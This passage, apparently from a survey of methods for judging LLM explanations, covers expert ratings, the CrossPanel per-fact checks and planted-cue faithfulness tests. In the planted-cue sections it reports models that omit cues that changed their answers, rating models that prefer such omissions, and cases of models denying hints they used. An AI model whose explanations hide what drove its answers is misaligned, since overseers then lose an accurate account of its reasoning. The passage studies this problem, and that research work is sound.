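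A system can also restrict what the model is able to use. DeYoung and colleagues describe designs in which one model selects passages and a second model, given only those passages, produces the answer. The rest of the document can't influence the second model directly, so the selected passages are a reliable record of what it received. They may still not be the basis of the answer. The second model may answer from prior knowledge, and the first may select passages to fit an answer it has already reached. In the trial report, the first model could select sentences 3 and 7 because it had already reached "yes", and the second model would then probably answer "yes" too.

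## Whether written explanations track accuracy

Unlike a quotation, an explanation in a model's own words may describe things the source doesn't contain. For the trial report, a good explanation would be that an independent pharmacist kept the sealed envelopes until each participant had enrolled. A model could instead write that the enrolling nurse kept them, which misstates the report, or mention only that they were sealed, which omits who held them. It could also argue persuasively for a wrong answer by writing that staff could predict the next assignment because the envelopes were numbered in sequence. The envelopes were numbered, but staff couldn't tell from the numbers which assignment was inside.

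A text search can't detect any of these errors, so a person or another model has to compare the explanation with the source. The evaluator either rates the explanation as a whole, usually with a rubric that describes each score, or checks each stated fact separately.

### Ratings by people who know the answer

Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, had 17 practitioners review answers from eleven models to 22 short tasks in this field. The reviewers didn't know which model had written an answer, and they judged each one in the same order:

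1. Does it contain inaccurate or misleading information?
2. If the task asked for citations, is each one correct and relevant, invented, irrelevant or impossible to access?
3. How scientifically accurate is it, from 1 (poor) to 4 (expert)?
4. How well explained is it, on the same scale, regardless of whether the citations are correct?

In the 168 reviews, 37% of responses contained something inaccurate or misleading. Across the eleven models, average ratings for accuracy and explanation correlate at about 0.52, but with so few models a 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.85. The correlation falls to 0.33 without Llama 4 Scout, which had the best-rated explanations, and DeepSeek-R1, which had the worst. Donaldson and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low explanation score to the survey, which displayed the model's reasoning trace and its answer as one continuous text.

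The order of the questions may have produced some of the remaining association. Reviewers rated each explanation just after rating the accuracy of the same answer, and were told to disregard the citations but not the accuracy. An expert who has just called an answer inaccurate will probably rate its explanation lower. The explanation can also influence the accuracy rating. In a trial of the survey, reviewers reported that an accurate answer might count as misleading because of its explanation or formatting.

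A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half the explanations in each group are good. Explanation quality and accuracy are then unrelated. If a judge who knows the answers marks down 10 of the 20 good explanations for wrong answers, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.25:

(30 × 30 − 30 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 40 × 60) = 0.25

That is larger than the correlations of about 0.15 between evidence and accuracy in the studies of fact-checking and trial reports.

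Having different people rate the answer and the explanation would reduce the bias, although an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong without being told. Logic also accounts for part of the association. If every statement in a complete explanation is true and every step follows, the conclusion must be true, so a complete explanation of a wrong answer must contain a mistake. Finding more mistakes in explanations of wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model.

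The citation results show why separate ratings are useful. Reviewers found no invented citations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet its accuracy rating of 2.25 tied for second-lowest. Some models invented up to 40% of their citations. Because the number of citations was small, Donaldson and colleagues caution that even the models with no invented citations found could have a true invention rate of up to about 10%.

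### Checking each stated fact

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the overall rating with four narrower checks. Its benchmark has 2,650 multiple-choice questions about multi-panel scientific figures. For 2,155 of the questions, the model has to find something in one panel to know what to look up next. For example, one question requires finding the treatment group with a certain sensory score at six months and then reading that group's motor score at twelve months.

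The models had to choose one of four options and explain the choice briefly. For 251 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, compared each explanation with the figure and a reference record that people had reviewed. It checked four facts:

- **Object:** did the model pick the right sample or group?
- **Condition:** did it use the right treatment, time or rule of comparison?
- **Binding:** did it follow the object it picked to the matching place in another panel?
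- **Query:** did it read or calculate the value there correctly?

The judge assessed the last two for whatever object the model picked, even if it was the wrong one. It also distinguished explicit errors from facts the explanation left out. The joint score requires a right answer and all four facts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Right answer | Joint score | Right answers with an explicit error | Value read correctly |
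|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.70 | 66.14 | 8.42 | 80.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.11 | 57.37 | 18.78 | 70.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.31 | 62.55 | 10.61 | 71.71 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.92 | 56.97 | 17.34 | 68.13 |
| Grok 4.3 (reasoning off) | 61.35 | 49.00 | 17.53 | 62.15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.56 | 48.21 | 19.74 | 63.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.78 | 35.86 | 20.74 | 50.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 53.39 | 34.66 | 34.33 | 52.19 |
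| GPT-4o | 52.99 | 37.45 | 24.81 | 51.79 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.59 | 36.65 | 27.27 | 54.18 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 49.80 | 29.08 | 32.80 | 42.63 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 49.00 | 32.67 | 30.89 | 47.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46.22 | 19.12 | 48.28 | 35.06 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.02 | 14.34 | 56.64 | 26.69 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44.22 | 19.52 | 44.14 | 34.66 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the best model on both scores, gave 190 right answers. Of these, 16 came with an explicit error and 8 with an incomplete account of the evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave two more right answers than GPT-5.4 mini (181 against 179), which could easily be chance, but had a lower joint score. The difference in errors is larger, as 34 of DeepSeek's right answers came with one, compared with 19 of GPT-5.4 mini's.

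The judge's knowing the answer is less of a problem for these error rates than it is for the life-cycle experts' ratings. The error rates cover only right answers, so a judge influenced by the outcome would probably be too lenient and report too few errors. But Lu and colleagues don't report in the main paper how often people agreed with GPT-6 Astra's verdicts.

More accurate models also made fewer errors in explaining their right answers. Across the 15 models, accuracy and this error rate correlate at about −0.86. Guessing could produce most of that pattern. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it understands the figure and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. If A is its accuracy, the share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is:

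(1 − A) / 3A

This gives 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 41% for Molmo2-8B, compared with actual error rates of 8% and 57%. Other results also suggest that many right answers came partly from luck or from clues in the options. Six models that Lu and colleagues tested without the figures still answered 30% to 35% of the questions correctly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed its answer on 82 of 247 questions when the options appeared in a different order, although its average accuracy stayed almost the same.

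Wrong answers can include correct facts. Gemini read the value correctly in 202 responses but gave only 190 right answers, so at least 12 of its wrong answers included a correct reading. In a question comparing human and mouse cells, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked the human group and read its plot accurately, but the question was about the mouse group, so checking the reading against the plot would not reveal the error.

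Lu and colleagues then tried to repair the errors on 57 questions. A hint naming the right object and condition, but not the value, raised the number of correct readings by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 29 to 42 and its accuracy by 14 points. Giving it enlarged sections of the figure instead of the hint raised correct readings only to 30. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the hint raised correct readings from 25 to 32 but left the number of right answers at 32. With both the hint and the enlarged sections, it reached 36 correct readings and 39 right answers. Better evidence in the explanation therefore doesn't always lead to a better answer.

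Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right on 68% of 247 questions when it had to explain its choice briefly and 48% when it had to give only the answer. But explanations don't always help. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding written reasoning to the training examples for LLaMA-2-7B, a much older model, lowered its accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks.

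### Planting a cue

An explanation can get every fact right and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues, such as a suggested answer, that pushed models towards particular answers, and found that the explanations didn't mention the cues.

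Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a typical version:

1. A model answers a question about which culture built temple mounds. It correctly chooses "Mississippian".
2. The researchers add a sentence to the prompt stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", and the model answers again.
3. If the model switches to "Hohokam", a second model judges whether the explanation describes the professor's influence. Repeating the professor's opinion isn't enough.

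The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations describe the cue's influence. Models typically switched answers 10% to 30% of the time with a cue and 1% to 5% of the time without one, so some switches have other causes. A few explanations may therefore lower the score by omitting a cue that had no effect.

Chua and Evans compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model built on the same base. The rate depended on the cue. When examples in the prompt marked the right answers with a black square, and the square then marked a wrong answer, R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was near zero.

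*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of cue and found lower rates of acknowledgment, 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds on 12 reasoning models whose trained parameters are public. The models switched to the wrong answer that a cue suggested in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the cue in 70% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

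R1's acknowledgment rate was 75% in this experiment, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young gives three likely reasons: the cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. The choice of judge alone can change the rate substantially. For cues that cited a professor, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgments in 54% of cases, while a method that searched for telltale phrases and then sent unclear cases to three other models found them in 97%. Much of that gap probably comes from traces that mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

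Readers often don't see the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the cue, in a slightly different selection of 10,506 cases:

| | Final answer mentions the cue | Final answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In two-thirds of these cases, the final answer did not mention the cue. None of the final answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, mentioned it. The word search counts common words such as "source" and "evaluation", so the models may credit the cues in their traces less often than the table suggests.

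Training on quality ratings could encourage such omissions. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses to the same question, and it preferred the ones that didn't mention the cue. A rater who doesn't know that the cue changed the answer may prefer a confident argument about mound builders to an admission that the model deferred to a professor. This is only indirect evidence that training has this effect, because Chua and Evans couldn't examine the rating systems that developers use in training and used GPT-4o in their place.

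These tests can't show whether honest explanations go with accurate answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a common scoring method in which the cue always suggests a wrong answer. Researchers count only questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong, so every scored answer is wrong. Across the 12 models in *Lie to Me*, acknowledgment correlates with accuracy on the questions without cues, at about 0.69, but this compares different models, so general ability could explain it.

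### Omission and causal influence

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a cue is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a few sentences can't report them all. On this view, an explanation could accurately describe part of the process without mentioning the cue.

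Their best evidence comes from mixing prompts and explanations. They used only explanations that didn't mention the cue and measured the probability P of the answer it suggested:

- Direct effect = P(question with cue, original explanation) − P(original question, original explanation)
- Indirect effect = P(original question, explanation written with the cue) − P(original question, original explanation)

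The indirect effect of the professor cue was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three data sets. It should have been close to zero if the models had written their explanations only to justify answers they had already chosen. Instead, the professor's opinion changed what the models wrote, and that text then made the suggested answer more likely.

This is good evidence that the explanations affected the answers, but it doesn't show that they accurately report what caused those answers. A model might emphasise evidence for the Hohokam because of the professor and then choose "Hohokam" because of that evidence. The reader would see the evidence but not why the model emphasised it. An auditor would have the same problem if an applicant's name led a model to focus on the weak points of her application.

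Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the cue. With 16 attempts, the rate for the professor cue rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, but a model that mentioned the professor in just 13% of its explanations would also have about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. A reader who received only one of those explanations would usually see no mention of the professor. For the other kinds of cue, extra attempts made little difference in the small models, as one would expect if their explanations almost never mentioned the cue.

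The judge in these experiments was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only explanations that contained no words from the cue, and reached the same conclusions.

An explanation that mentions a planted cue isn't necessarily faithful either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to make models acknowledge such cues more often by changing their internal activations. This could make a model focus more on the planted cue without making it more likely to disclose other influences. Since the cues are misleading, the model could then acknowledge them more often but give worse answers.

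Some recent results are encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with cues that have to be decoded, such as an arithmetic expression that encodes an answer. Models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Nobody had told them to hide it, so the result may not hold for a model with a reason to do so. However, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using one.

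### When an incomplete explanation helps

An explanation can help a reviewer check a model's answer without revealing what caused it. For example, a model asked whether a trial concealed allocation could guess "yes" because most trials do, and still write, accurately, that an independent pharmacist held the sealed envelopes. The reviewer could check that detail, but it isn't why the model answered "yes". If the model had instead relied on the tablets being identical, and said so, the reviewer could see that its reasoning was bad.

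A partial explanation can expose a mistake. In *Lie to Me*, every answer that models switched after seeing a planted cue was wrong, so the 70% of traces that acknowledged the cue gave readers a reason to doubt the answer. The other 30% gave no such warning, but that doesn't show that nothing influenced the model. To judge how useful the warnings are, we would also need to know how often models mention a cue and still answer correctly.

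False alarms are a problem for CrossPanel's checks too. A reader who rejected every response that didn't include all four facts would discard 24 of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 190 right answers, which may be acceptable, but also 77 of Molmo2-8B's 113. The published averages don't show how many wrong answers this rule would catch.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, directly measured how much reasoning traces help a reader, using small models as the readers. They took traces from 12 models on maths, science and logic problems that all 12 had solved. They gave a small model progressively longer openings of each trace and had it try to answer the problem each time. They rated a trace as more helpful the more often the small model answered correctly.

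The more accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, perhaps because a strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness with 70% accuracy. The most accurate model therefore may not give answers that are easy to check.

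Helpful traces also made it easier for weak models to verify solutions in maths and logic, where each step can be checked against the one before. The benefit was smaller for problems that depend on facts, because a reader can follow an argument and still not know whether its premises are true. Questions about a trial report mostly depend on facts, so a model's explanation is much easier to check if it gives a sentence number for each fact.
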